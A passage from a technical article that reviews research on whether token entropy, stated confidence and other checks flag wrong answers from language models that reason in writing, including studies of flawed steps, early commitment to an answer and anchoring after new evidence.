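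| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B, direct | Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned | Phi-4-mini, direct | Phi-4-mini, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 (24%) | 0.73 (51%) | 0.65 (27%) | 0.63 (58%) |
| Physics | 0.65 (27%) | 0.68 (42%) | 0.65 (32%) | 0.62 (39%) |
| Chemistry | 0.69 (23%) | 0.65 (41%) | 0.62 (34%) | 0.65 (43%) |
| Biology | 0.79 (59%) | 0.77 (56%) | 0.85 (67%) | 0.65 (48%) |
| Economics | 0.77 (44%) | 0.70 (48%) | 0.79 (55%) | 0.61 (47%) |
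| Law | 0.63 (24%) | 0.60 (24%) | 0.64 (29%) | 0.55 (26%) |
| Low number of steps | 0.72 (42%) | 0.69 (49%) | 0.78 (48%) | 0.64 (46%) |
| High number of steps | 0.64 (27%) | 0.65 (26%) | 0.59 (33%) | 0.53 (32%) |
| All questions | 0.72 (33%) | 0.68 (41%) | 0.72 (40%) | 0.61 (43%) |

The AUROC fell most in subjects where the flag had worked best. For Phi-4-mini, it fell by 0.20 in biology and 0.18 in economics, but by only 0.02 in mathematics. The gap between questions with few and many steps narrowed in both models, mainly because the flag got worse on questions with few steps.

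Phi-4-mini's accuracy in biology also fell, from 67% to 48%, which may mean that the reasoning prompt suited it badly. With a similar prompt that let the model decline to answer, its accuracy was 71% on the questions it answered. But the AUROC was still only 0.67, far below the 0.85 for direct answers, so the drop in accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason the flag was weaker.

### Is mathematics itself the problem?

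For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the AUROC for mathematics rose from 0.69 to 0.73, moving it from the middle of the 14 subjects to joint second with psychology, behind only biology. The rise itself is uncertain, because with 1,351 questions chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.04. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy is inherently uninformative about mathematics, since the flag worked better there than in most subjects once the same model had room to calculate on the same questions.

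Part of the reason is probably that the model guessed less. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 24% to 51%. Under the earlier idealised assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses among ten options, that change would raise the best possible AUROC from 0.82 to 0.95. The observed rise was much smaller, so the flag got worse relative to this limit even here. The assumption fits reasoned answers less well, though, because many of their errors come from miscalculation rather than guessing. Phi-4-mini's accuracy in mathematics also doubled, but its AUROC didn't rise.

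Subjects where accuracy stayed the same allow a cleaner comparison, because the share of lucky guesses should have changed little. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was the same to the nearest percent in law, history, psychology and philosophy, and its AUROC fell by 0.03 or 0.04 in each. Phi-4-mini's accuracy in computer science was 41% both times, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Each of Qwen's drops could be chance, but all four were in the same direction.

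Written reasoning seems to help the flag by replacing lucky guesses with worked answers, but to hurt it by fixing the answer letter before the answer step. The two effects can roughly cancel out in mathematics, while the benefit is small for questions that mainly need recall. This evidence comes from two small models, and the balance might differ in a stronger one.

Written reasoning improved accuracy on mathematics questions but not on questions rated as needing many steps. Either the many-step questions were too hard for models of this size, or the rating reflects something other than the kind of calculation that writing helps with. "Reasoning-heavy" covers both groups, so it would be misleading to judge the flag on all such questions together.

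### When falling entropy is a sign of progress

As a model reasons, it usually becomes more certain of its final answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that this certainty can grow without the model getting closer to the right answer.

The counterexample is a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. It then writes one of two first steps with equal probability. One step raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, so the model becomes more certain even when the step favors the wrong answer.

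They measure progress by the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Its average here is

½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = ½ ln 0.36 ≈ −0.51

The expected progress is negative even though the entropy always falls. The average probability of the correct answer stays at 0.5, but its log-probability falls more when the probability drops to 0.1 than it rises when the probability increases to 0.9.

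Falling entropy tracks correctness under what Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the stepwise informativeness assumption. The assumption is that steps that reduce the entropy of the answer also raise the log probability of the correct answer, on average. Individual steps may still lower it, and the assumption does not restrict steps that leave the entropy unchanged or raise it.

The model draws each step from its own distribution, so the probability of the correct answer, averaged over all the possible next steps, equals its probability before the step. The average log change over *all* steps therefore can't be positive. The assumption can hold only if the losses occur on steps that don't reduce the entropy.

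Suppose a model chooses between two answers and starts with probability 0.80 on the correct one. Two thirds of the time it writes a step that raises this to 0.95, and one third of the time it writes a step that lowers it to 0.50. The first kind of step cuts the entropy from 0.50 to 0.20 nats and raises the log-probability of the correct answer by ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.17. The second raises the entropy to 0.69 nats. If the model instead starts with 0.80 on the *wrong* answer and its steps change that probability in the same way, the step that cuts the entropy lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.05, reducing its log-probability by 1.39. With two options, then, falling entropy is a good sign if the model already favors the correct answer and a bad sign if it doesn't.

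### Testing the condition

Checking the assumption at every step would take too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran a simpler test. They stopped the reasoning at regular intervals and sampled 16 continuations from each point. They used the final answers to estimate the entropy and the probability of the correct answer, then calculated the correlation between the entropy and the negative log of that probability. A positive correlation means that as the model becomes more certain, it tends to give the correct answer a higher probability. The entropy here measures how much the final answers vary across continuations, which is different from next-token entropy at the answer step.

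Training after pretraining usually strengthened the link. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the average correlation was −0.32 for the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for the version trained to follow instructions. On algebra problems from MATH, a competition-level test, the two values were −0.39 and 0.49. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception on GSM8K, where its pretrained version already had a correlation of 0.68. On MATH, the correlations for both versions of that model were close to zero.

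To test whether training causes the change, the researchers trained a small pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, on worked GSM8K solutions. The correlation started negative and became positive as training went on. The GSM8K solutions all lead to correct answers, whereas reasoning in ordinary web text may not, so the model learns reasoning that goes with being right.

The weaker results on MATH fit the two-option example, since a model will more often favor the wrong option on problems beyond its ability. The result for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, needs a different explanation. Its correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at 600 tokens and counted replies with no readable answer as a separate answer. Long reasoning on a hard problem could easily exceed that limit, and the entropy would then fall as more continuations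 ended with no answer.

### Reasoning models and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were trained to write long reasoning in which they try alternatives, check results and go back. Every model had to solve the question, assess its answer and choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

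By their count, the reasoning models were better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Six of those comparisons are doubtful because the published figures for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to another model's, QwQ, but the pattern is clear without them. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model had nearly the same accuracy (73% and 72%), but R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for Qwen2.5. On NonambigQA, another factual set, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), yet its stated confidence had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

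The exceptions by that count all concerned AUROC on multiple-choice tests. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when its result was among the options. When it wasn't, the model picked the closest option, as GPT-4o did with the underwater lens, and stated 85%. A missing result is a good clue that something has gone wrong, so even a model that uses only two confidence levels can rank its answers fairly well.

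Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at ten evenly spaced points and asked for the answer and confidence each time. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning models wrote more. The ordinary models mostly showed no steady trend, and on NonambigQA they were best calibrated before writing any reasoning and worse by the end. This matches what Fu and colleagues found for token probabilities. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because nearly all the improvement is in models with a different style of reasoning.

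To see what made the difference, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to leave only the steps supporting the final answer, removing alternatives and changes of direction. They then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for its confidence again. The calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning (0.15), though the edited reasoning gave a somewhat higher AUROC than no reasoning (0.73 against 0.69).

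Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Making the reasoning models write for longer didn't reliably help.

### Why the two measures can diverge

Answer-time entropy and stated confidence can differ because they come from different predictions. At the answer step, the model predicts which letter comes next in the text, whereas when it states its confidence, it predicts a description of how likely that answer is to be correct.

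Suppose the reasoning on the lamp question ends, "It could be 15 if the broken lamps still count, but I think they don't, so 12." The next letter is almost certainly B, the option for 12, so a probability of 0.99 for B is reasonable. A stated confidence of 70% that 12 is correct would be just as reasonable, because the reasoning leaves some doubt about how to read the question. It would be a mistake to treat the 0.99 as the probability that the answer is correct.

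A history question in the same study shows the difference in a real reply. R1-Distill-Qwen was asked to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. Whenever the researchers interrupted its reasoning, it answered Cleisthenes. Its stated confidence rose when the reasoning mentioned that he had created the council, fell when it mentioned Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

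Reasoning that includes rejected alternatives may give the model indirect evidence about H(A | q), because an alternative that took three sentences to dismiss might well have been the final answer in another run. This conjecture would explain why removing the alternatives did so much damage. Yoon and colleagues tested only stated confidence, not the token probabilities at the answer step, so their results don't show how the two would compare on the same replies.

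Stated confidence is also limited as a flag for errors, because the reasoning models rarely chose a level below 55%, even on NonambigQA, where most of them got about half the questions right. Their calibration errors on that dataset were around 0.2 or higher.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Part of the excess confidence seems to depend on who gave the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight chat models MMLU questions with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other the user supplied it. The researchers did this with all four options for each question, so the models also assessed answers they would not have chosen.

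The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Average confidence was higher by 0.16, 0.18 and 0.27, respectively, when the answer was presented as the model's own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

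Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They totaled 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the user gave the answer, and 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own. The models were overconfident in both versions, and much more so in the second.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer's appearance in the model's own reply counts as evidence for it, since an uncertain model would have produced a different answer. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the experiment confidence rose even though the model hadn't chosen it.

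The MMLU prompts contained an answer letter with no written reasoning, so the letter alone is enough to produce the effect. Several paragraphs of the model's own reasoning might strengthen it, but the experiment didn't test this. The effect also doesn't account for most of the miscalibration in chat models. When the same study measured direct answers, training pretrained models to follow instructions raised the calibration error by 0.13 on average, and adding the chat format raised it by another 0.03.

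The result suggests a simple change, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. But the study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the change makes errors easier to detect.

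## Confident errors from flawed steps and from early commitment

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a confident error in two ways. It can get a step wrong and then reason correctly from the mistake, or it can settle early on an answer that a familiar pattern suggests and never overturn it. Either way, the text before the answer step already points to one option, so answer-time entropy is low. A flawed step happens at a particular place in the text, where some uncertainty might still show. Early commitment is harder to locate because it may not involve a false statement.

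### One example of each

Suppose a cinema has 14 rows of 23 seats, and customers have taken 57 of them. How many seats are free? The options are 255 (A), 265 (B), 275 (C) and 322 (D). The model splits the multiplication into 14 × 20 = 280 and 14 × 3 = 32, but the second product should be 42. The rest of its arithmetic is correct (280 + 32 = 312, and 312 − 57 = 255), so it chooses A instead of the correct answer, B.

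Suppose the model gave "32" a probability of 0.95 and "42" a probability of 0.05 when it wrote the wrong product. The entropy at that point was 0.20 nats, but it may be close to zero at the answer step.

For early commitment, suppose a user wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. But questions about short distances usually call for walking, so a model may favour that answer from the start. It might then write that walking takes a minute or two, saves fuel and is good exercise, and recommend walking. Those reasons are all true, so there is no faulty step to correct, but they omit the deciding fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

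The two can also combine, for instance if a model that already favours an option writes a false step in support of it.

### How uncertain models are at a wrong step

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at the points where models go wrong in long chains of reasoning. They used seven tasks whose length they could vary without changing the skill involved. These included tracking a coin through up to 50 flips, multiplying long numbers, joining the last letters of a list of words, and adding and subtracting up to 50 numbers.

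Most errors were of a few types. When Qwen2.5-7B tracked 50 flips, 79% of its errors came from writing the wrong person's name for the next flip. In its longest multiplications, 96% of errors came from picking the wrong digit or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places. The researchers could therefore compare right and wrong predictions at the same kind of position.

They also tried to correct errors while the model was writing. Whenever a token's entropy exceeded 0.3, their program switched off selected attention heads, components that move information between tokens, and had the model predict the token again. In another version, they told the program where the errors were. The table gives the range of average entropies across the seven tasks and the average gain in accuracy from each version. The entropies are in nats if the researchers used natural logarithms.

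| Model | Entropy at right steps | Entropy at wrong steps | Gain, entropy threshold | Gain, known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005–0.152 | 0.348–0.694 | 4.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.000–0.015 | 0.139–0.266 | 6.4 points | 11.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000–0.035 | 0.073–0.241 | 6.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000–0.021 | 0.000–0.382 | 1.6 points | 5.6 points |

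Wrong steps had higher average entropy than right ones in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen3-8B on joining letters, where both averages were 0.000. That model got only 53% of the ten-word lists right, so it made many errors there with practically no sign of doubt. (Li and colleagues ran it without its long reasoning mode.)

The difference is consistent, but the entropies are still low. An average of 0.20 nats could mean that every wrong step has a 95–5 split, as in the cinema example. It could also mean that 29% of the wrong steps are even choices between two tokens, at 0.69 nats, and the rest are completely confident. A threshold of 0.3 nats would catch none of the errors in the first case and 29% in the second.

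The accuracy gains also suggest that the threshold missed many errors or interrupted too many correct steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold achieved about a third of the improvement that was possible with known error positions, and for Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B it achieved about half.

Long chains make detection harder because wrong steps are rare. Qwen2.5-7B solved 39% of the 50-number problems. If each of the 49 operations had the same independent chance of going wrong, and the model never recovered from an error, a 2% error rate per step would explain that score. A typical wrong solution would then contain one or two wrong steps. A threshold that flagged only 5% of the correct steps would still produce two or three false alarms in each solution.

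Switching off attention heads also showed why entropy might rise at a wrong step. In a sample of ten coin-flip errors by Qwen2.5-7B, switching off any one of several heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. Li and colleagues conclude that right and wrong continuations compete inside the model and that certain heads favor the wrong one. But the average entropy at these errors was only about 0.1 nats, so the right continuation can have considerable support inside the model but very little probability in the output.

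### Wrong solutions with confident calculations

A study of mathematical word problems found much less difference between right and wrong solutions. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, looked at every number that a model calculated in its written solution, leaving out numbers that already appeared in the question. They took the highest entropy among these numbers, H_max, and converted it into a confidence score:

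c = exp(−H_max)

The least certain calculation determines the solution's score, so a score above 0.5 means that none of the calculated numbers had an entropy above 0.69 nats.

They first applied the score to models with standard training, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24.4% of wrong solutions scored above 0.5, compared with 20.1% of right ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.3% and 13.1%. Flagging every solution with a score of 0.5 or below would catch 76% of Llama's wrong solutions but also flag 80% of its right ones.

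These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies use very different standards for confidence. An entropy of 0.20 nats, which is high for a wrong step in Qwen2.5-7B's long chains, corresponds to a score of 0.82. Of the 28 averages for wrong steps, 27 would count as confident under Wang and Zhang's 0.5 threshold. The model can therefore be less certain at a wrong step than at a right step of the same kind and still pass that threshold.

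The highest entropy in a solution may also have nothing to do with the error. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high value, and a model may be uncertain only about which of two correct calculations to do first. The mistake may also come before any number appears. If a model adds where it should subtract, it can do the addition correctly and with full confidence. The uncertainty, if there was any, would have been in the words that introduced the calculation. Wang and Zhang's figures show how often a wrong solution contains only confident calculations, but not how often the wrong calculation itself was confident.

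Wang and Zhang also don't specify which test questions they used for the comparison, so it is hard to account for accuracy and difficulty. Still, the results show that training can change the relationship between confidence and correctness. They rewarded confident right solutions, penalized confident wrong ones, and changed the worked solutions used in training. The share of Llama's wrong solutions above 0.5 then fell to 15.3%, while the share of its right solutions above 0.5 rose to 32.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares became 10.4% of wrong solutions and 16.7% of right ones.

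### The car-wash question

The car-wash example comes from an experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Jo had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend walking, and tested whether Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, would do the same. Jo tested the model with five versions of the system prompt, which gives it general instructions before the question. One required the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), and another included a user profile stating that the car was in the driveway.

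Jo ran each version 20 times with random sampling and once with greedy decoding, both with and without Qwen3's thinking mode, for a total of 210 replies. A reply counted as a wrong commitment if the first recommendation in the model's own voice was to walk. The table gives the rates in the sampled replies.

| System prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role only | 90% | 90% |
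| Role and STAR format | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, STAR format and user profile | 100% | 85% |

All ten greedy replies were also wrong. Across all 210 replies, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Nine of the ten correct replies came from thinking mode, but the error rate in sampled replies, averaged over the five prompts, was only slightly lower with thinking (89%) than without it (95%). With 100 replies in each group, chance could produce that difference.

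Jo suggests that the STAR format commits the model to the error by making it fill in an action early. This would fit the 100% rates in the third row, but the last prompt also included the format, and its rate with thinking was only 85%.

In a representative piece of reasoning, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort. It considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but moved on without working out where the car was. It then recommended "Walk to the car wash".

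Jo didn't measure entropy, but the sampled replies show roughly how little the answers varied. If 17 out of 20 replies recommend walking and 3 recommend driving, the entropy of the answers is 0.42 nats. If all 20 recommend walking, it is zero. Running this question several times would therefore give only a weak warning, or none, even though the most common answer is wrong.

### The cut-off that nearly reversed the result

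In Jo's first full run, thinking seemed to help considerably. The rates of wrong commitment in thinking mode ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the prompt. But this run limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and 35 of the thinking-mode replies contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had stopped mid-reasoning because they had reached the limit.

These unfinished replies couldn't count as wrong commitments, so they lowered the error rate even though they contained no correct answer. Jo ran all the thinking-mode replies again with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None were cut off, and the rates rose to between 85% and 100%. Without this check, Jo would have concluded that thinking reduced the problem. Any comparison of reasoning modes should report how many replies ended without an answer, separately from how many were wrong.

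The corrected result is clear for this question and this model, but it doesn't show how common early commitment is. The question has an obvious but misleading answer, and one 8-billion-parameter model may not represent larger or newer ones. Qwen3-8B also graded its own replies. Its grades matched human labels in 62 of 64 test cases, and Jo found no mistakes in 20 grades checked by hand.

### What the internal evidence adds

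A high error rate doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. It might have favoured walking before it wrote anything, or it might have reached that conclusion from the considerations it listed. To investigate, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Jo gave the oracle states from before the recommendation and asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

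Given states from immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies. When Jo gave it states from unrelated prompts on topics such as philosophy and cooking, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so something in the car-wash states made "walk" more likely. But unrelated prompts are a weak comparison, because the oracle could have detected that the text was about walking a short distance without detecting any decision.

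The six replies that ended correctly add to this doubt. For five of them, the oracle answered "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving. Jo interprets this as walking being the model's default, which reasoning occasionally overrode late. It is also possible that the oracle was not reading the model's decision at all, since a decision to drive should have been visible at that point.

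Jo describes the internal evidence as preliminary, and it has several limitations. Among the 16 replies that recommended walking, "walk" readings rose from 6 at the start of the reply to 10 just before the recommendation, which is not a statistically significant increase. All the states came from a single layer. The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the states included the recommendation itself, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases with the walk-or-drive question, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give.

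### Finding when an answer takes the lead

Another way to look for early commitment is to interrupt the reasoning and see which answer the model favours at that point. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The test has five steps:

1. Let the model write its complete reasoning and answer for each multiple-choice question, and keep the questions it gets wrong.
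2. Cut the reasoning after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. The image and the question stay the same.
3. At each cut, score every option as the final answer, and rescale the scores so that they add up to 1.
4. Find the first cut at which the wrong option the model finally chose has the highest score and keeps it at every later cut.
5. Count the error as premature commitment if this happens at the 50% cut or earlier.

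The fourth step requires a lasting lead because the favourite can change more than once. The table gives invented scores for one error.

| Reasoning kept | Option finally chosen (wrong) | Correct option | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.30 | correct |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.29 | wrong |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.38 | correct |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.02 | wrong |

The wrong option first takes the lead at 25%, loses it at 50%, and regains it at 75%, so this error doesn't count as premature commitment.

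Across five sets of multiple-choice questions, an average of 33.8% of errors counted as early commitment, meaning that the wrong option took its lasting lead by the midpoint. In the rest, the wrong option took that lead later, so most of these errors don't fit the description of a model that commits to an answer early and then only justifies it.

Pan and colleagues also averaged the scores at each cut. Before any reasoning, the correct option scored 0.285, against 0.268 for the wrong option the model later chose. By the 25% cut, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end. They conclude that the model settles on the wrong option after only a quarter of its reasoning.

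The averages don't justify that conclusion for individual errors, since only about a third had settled even by the midpoint. The average lead of 0.019 is also very small, although large individual leads in opposite directions may have cancelled out. But the test counts any lead, however narrow, so an option can stay ahead from the 25% cut onward while the model is still very uncertain. Reporting the size of the lead, or the entropy over the options, at each cut would help.

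### The missing figure for right answers

Settling early is harmless when the answer is right. A model that recognises the correct option immediately and then explains it would also favour that option throughout. Interpreting the 33.8% requires knowing how often right answers settle by the midpoint, but Pan and colleagues kept only the wrong answers for this test.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and settles on 34% of its wrong answers by the midpoint. The table shows what early settling would mean at three possible rates of early settling among the right answers.

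| Right answers that settle by the midpoint | Accuracy when the answer settles early | Accuracy when it settles late |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 of 256 (47%) | 480 of 744 (65%) |
| 34% | 204 of 340 (60%) | 396 of 660 (60%) |
| 70% | 420 of 556 (76%) | 180 of 444 (41%) |

Early settling would be a warning sign in the first case, uninformative in the second and a good sign in the third. The third case seems plausible for a test with many easy questions, because a model can often answer them without much reasoning. A fair comparison would also have to match right and wrong answers by question difficulty and reasoning length.

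### Starting a puzzle from a wrong position

Even if early commitment were more common among errors, that wouldn't show that it caused them. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tests for causation on grid puzzles by comparing how often certain mistakes appear with how much damage they do when a researcher introduces them deliberately.

GPT-5-mini first labeled 750 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek V3.2. Premature commitment, defined as adopting a provably wrong configuration and continuing with it for at least three steps, appeared in 32% of the 455 failed attempts. The similarity to the 33.8% in the image study is a coincidence, since the two studies used different definitions, tasks and models.

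The experiment used two kinds of puzzle. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue. DeepSeek V3.2 received 300 puzzles of each kind with about 15% of the correct solution filled in, and had to continue from there. In the premature-commitment version, the researchers replaced the correct beginning with a branch that went wrong at the first move but didn't yet break an obvious rule.

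Accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. (These figures come from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives about 11 points for both puzzles.) Accuracy with the correct beginning was close to the model's normal score, so most of the drop probably came from the misleading start.

The other mistakes show that how often a mistake occurs is a poor guide to how much it hurts accuracy. Repeating the same reasoning was as common as premature commitment, at 33% of failed attempts, but adding repetitions had no measurable effect. Violations of a puzzle's rules appeared in only 4% of failed attempts, but inserting one lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzles.

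These results are good evidence that a wrong start can cause errors the model would otherwise have avoided. But the researchers supplied that start, so the experiment doesn't explain why a model would choose one itself. Premature commitment in a puzzle is also somewhat like a flawed step, because the model builds on a wrong position instead of defending a final answer. Telling the model to plan or showing it how to recover from mistakes didn't help reliably. None of 11 changes to the prompt significantly improved accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles.

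### Keeping an answer after the evidence changes

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models give up a stated answer when new information makes it wrong. Its conversations consist of general rules followed by updates such as exceptions. The rules are about invented things, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. In a similar example with real words, birds normally fly and Pip is a bird, so Pip probably flies. If the next message reveals that Pip belongs to a flightless species, the answer should change.

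After each update, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion held. Sadhu and colleagues calculated an anchoring rate, the share of cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its first prediction. For rules with exceptions, the rate was 0.43 for GPT-5.1 without explicit reasoning and 0.48 for Qwen3-32B without thinking. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B's rate fell to 0.03.

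Anchoring was less common when the rules concerned properties passed down through a hierarchy of categories. GPT-5.1's rate there was 0.05, and Qwen3-32B's was 0.22 without thinking and almost zero with it. A model's tendency to keep its first answer can therefore vary even within one test.

Some models also recognised that an update weakened the conclusion but didn't change their answer. Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled 85% of the updates that should have overturned a "yes", but gave the right new answer after only 15% of them. But the labels depended partly on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the update's effect before asking for the answer, Qwen3-32B correctly labelled 41% of such updates, down from 80%.

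Thinking mode nearly eliminated anchoring in this experiment but made little difference on the car-wash question. One possible reason is that each update in DERELAB states the new fact, so the model only has to work out its consequences. In the car-wash question, the model has to infer that the car must come along. If this explanation is right, written reasoning should help more against ignoring evidence than against failing to look for it. The two experiments can't settle this because they used Qwen3 models of different sizes and very different questions.

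DERELAB also differs from the cut-and-score test because its models had already given an answer when the new evidence arrived. The experiments with answers presented as a model's own showed that a model can become more confident in an answer merely because the answer appears in its earlier reply. A model might more easily give up an option that is only slightly ahead midway through its reasoning.

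### Does an early lead make the later reasoning irrelevant?

An early lead shows which option the model would favour if it had to answer at that point, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect. Suppose a model slightly favours option C halfway through and then checks it with a calculation. If the calculation supports C, C stays ahead, but a different result might have put another option ahead. The later reasoning can also turn a narrow lead into near certainty, which lowers answer-time entropy even if the ranking stays the same.

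Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled new continuations from the cut, which is a simple way to test how settled the answer was at that point. If all 16 continuations end at C, the answer was probably already settled. If only 9 do, C was already the most likely answer, but what the model wrote after the cut still helped determine the answer in the original run.

But 16 identical endings could still come from reasoning that matters. The model might do the same decisive calculation every time. To test for this, the researcher has to change the later text and keep the first half fixed:

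| Text after the cut | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The model's original second half | The normal result, for comparison |
| No further reasoning | Whether the second half changed the answer or its probability |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Whether any such change came merely from writing more |
| Correct reasoning towards another option | Whether the model can still change its answer |

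If the model keeps its answer when a researcher inserts correct reasoning towards another option, it is strongly committed to that answer. If the answer changes, the early lead was reversible, and the model made the original error because it didn't write the reasoning that would have corrected it. In the car-wash question, the researcher could insert a sentence just before the recommendation saying that the car has to be at the car wash. Inserting plausible but wrong reasoning before right answers would show whether those are easier to overturn.

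In a different intervention, Pan and colleagues kept all of the written reasoning and changed only how the model produced the final answer, by shifting some of its attention from text about the chosen option to relevant parts of the image. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. The final answer could therefore still change after the reasoning was complete. But this doesn't show what the second half of the reasoning contributed, because that half stayed in place.

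Jo describes work by Cox and colleagues (2026), who changed a model's early preference by altering its internal state before it began to reason. This reversed its answer in more than half of cases. Like the misleading starts in TopoBench, the result shows that an early state can influence the final answer. The influence may still pass through the reasoning, since a model that starts out favouring another option may also write different steps. Separating the effect of the early state from that of the written steps would require changing each while holding the other fixed.

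## Choosing a check for questions that need reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answer-time entropy is often low whether the answer is right or wrong, so an operator may need another check. The alternatives vary widely in how much compute and access to the model they need. Errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question are the hardest to catch, because most of these checks depend on signs of uncertainty.

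| Check | What it measures | Access it needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain entropy | Uncertainty about each next token, over the whole reply | Token probabilities for the reasoning | Almost none |
| Entropy over the course of reasoning | Whether the likely final answers converge step by step | A way to continue a half-written reply | Several short continuations per step |
| Sampled-answer entropy | Disagreement between final answers | Replies only | Several full runs |
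| Activation probe | Internal patterns that accompany errors | Model weights and labelled answers | Almost none after training |
| Independent verification | Agreement with a separate solution | A program, a second model or a person | A short program or a full solution |

### Chain entropy

Chain entropy summarises the token entropies over the written reasoning, usually as a mean or a maximum. If a 200-token solution has one even choice between two tokens and zero entropy at every other token, the maximum is 0.69 nats but the mean is only 0.003.

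*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several summaries on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem 20 times, producing 9,951 usable solutions.

| Summary of the token entropies | Average in right solutions | Average in wrong solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 nats | 0.37 nats | 0.746 |
| Largest rise between neighbouring tokens | 1.91 nats | 2.66 nats | 0.724 |
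| Maximum | 3.15 nats | 3.79 nats | 0.677 |

The maximum did worst, perhaps because even correct solutions contain very uncertain tokens. An entropy of 3.15 nats corresponds to an even choice among 23 tokens, and a model can easily be that uncertain about how to word its next sentence.

Problem difficulty doesn't explain the whole link between entropy and errors, although harder problems could raise both. The model gave both right and wrong solutions to 463 of the problems, and on 88% of these, the wrong solutions had higher mean entropy than the right ones.

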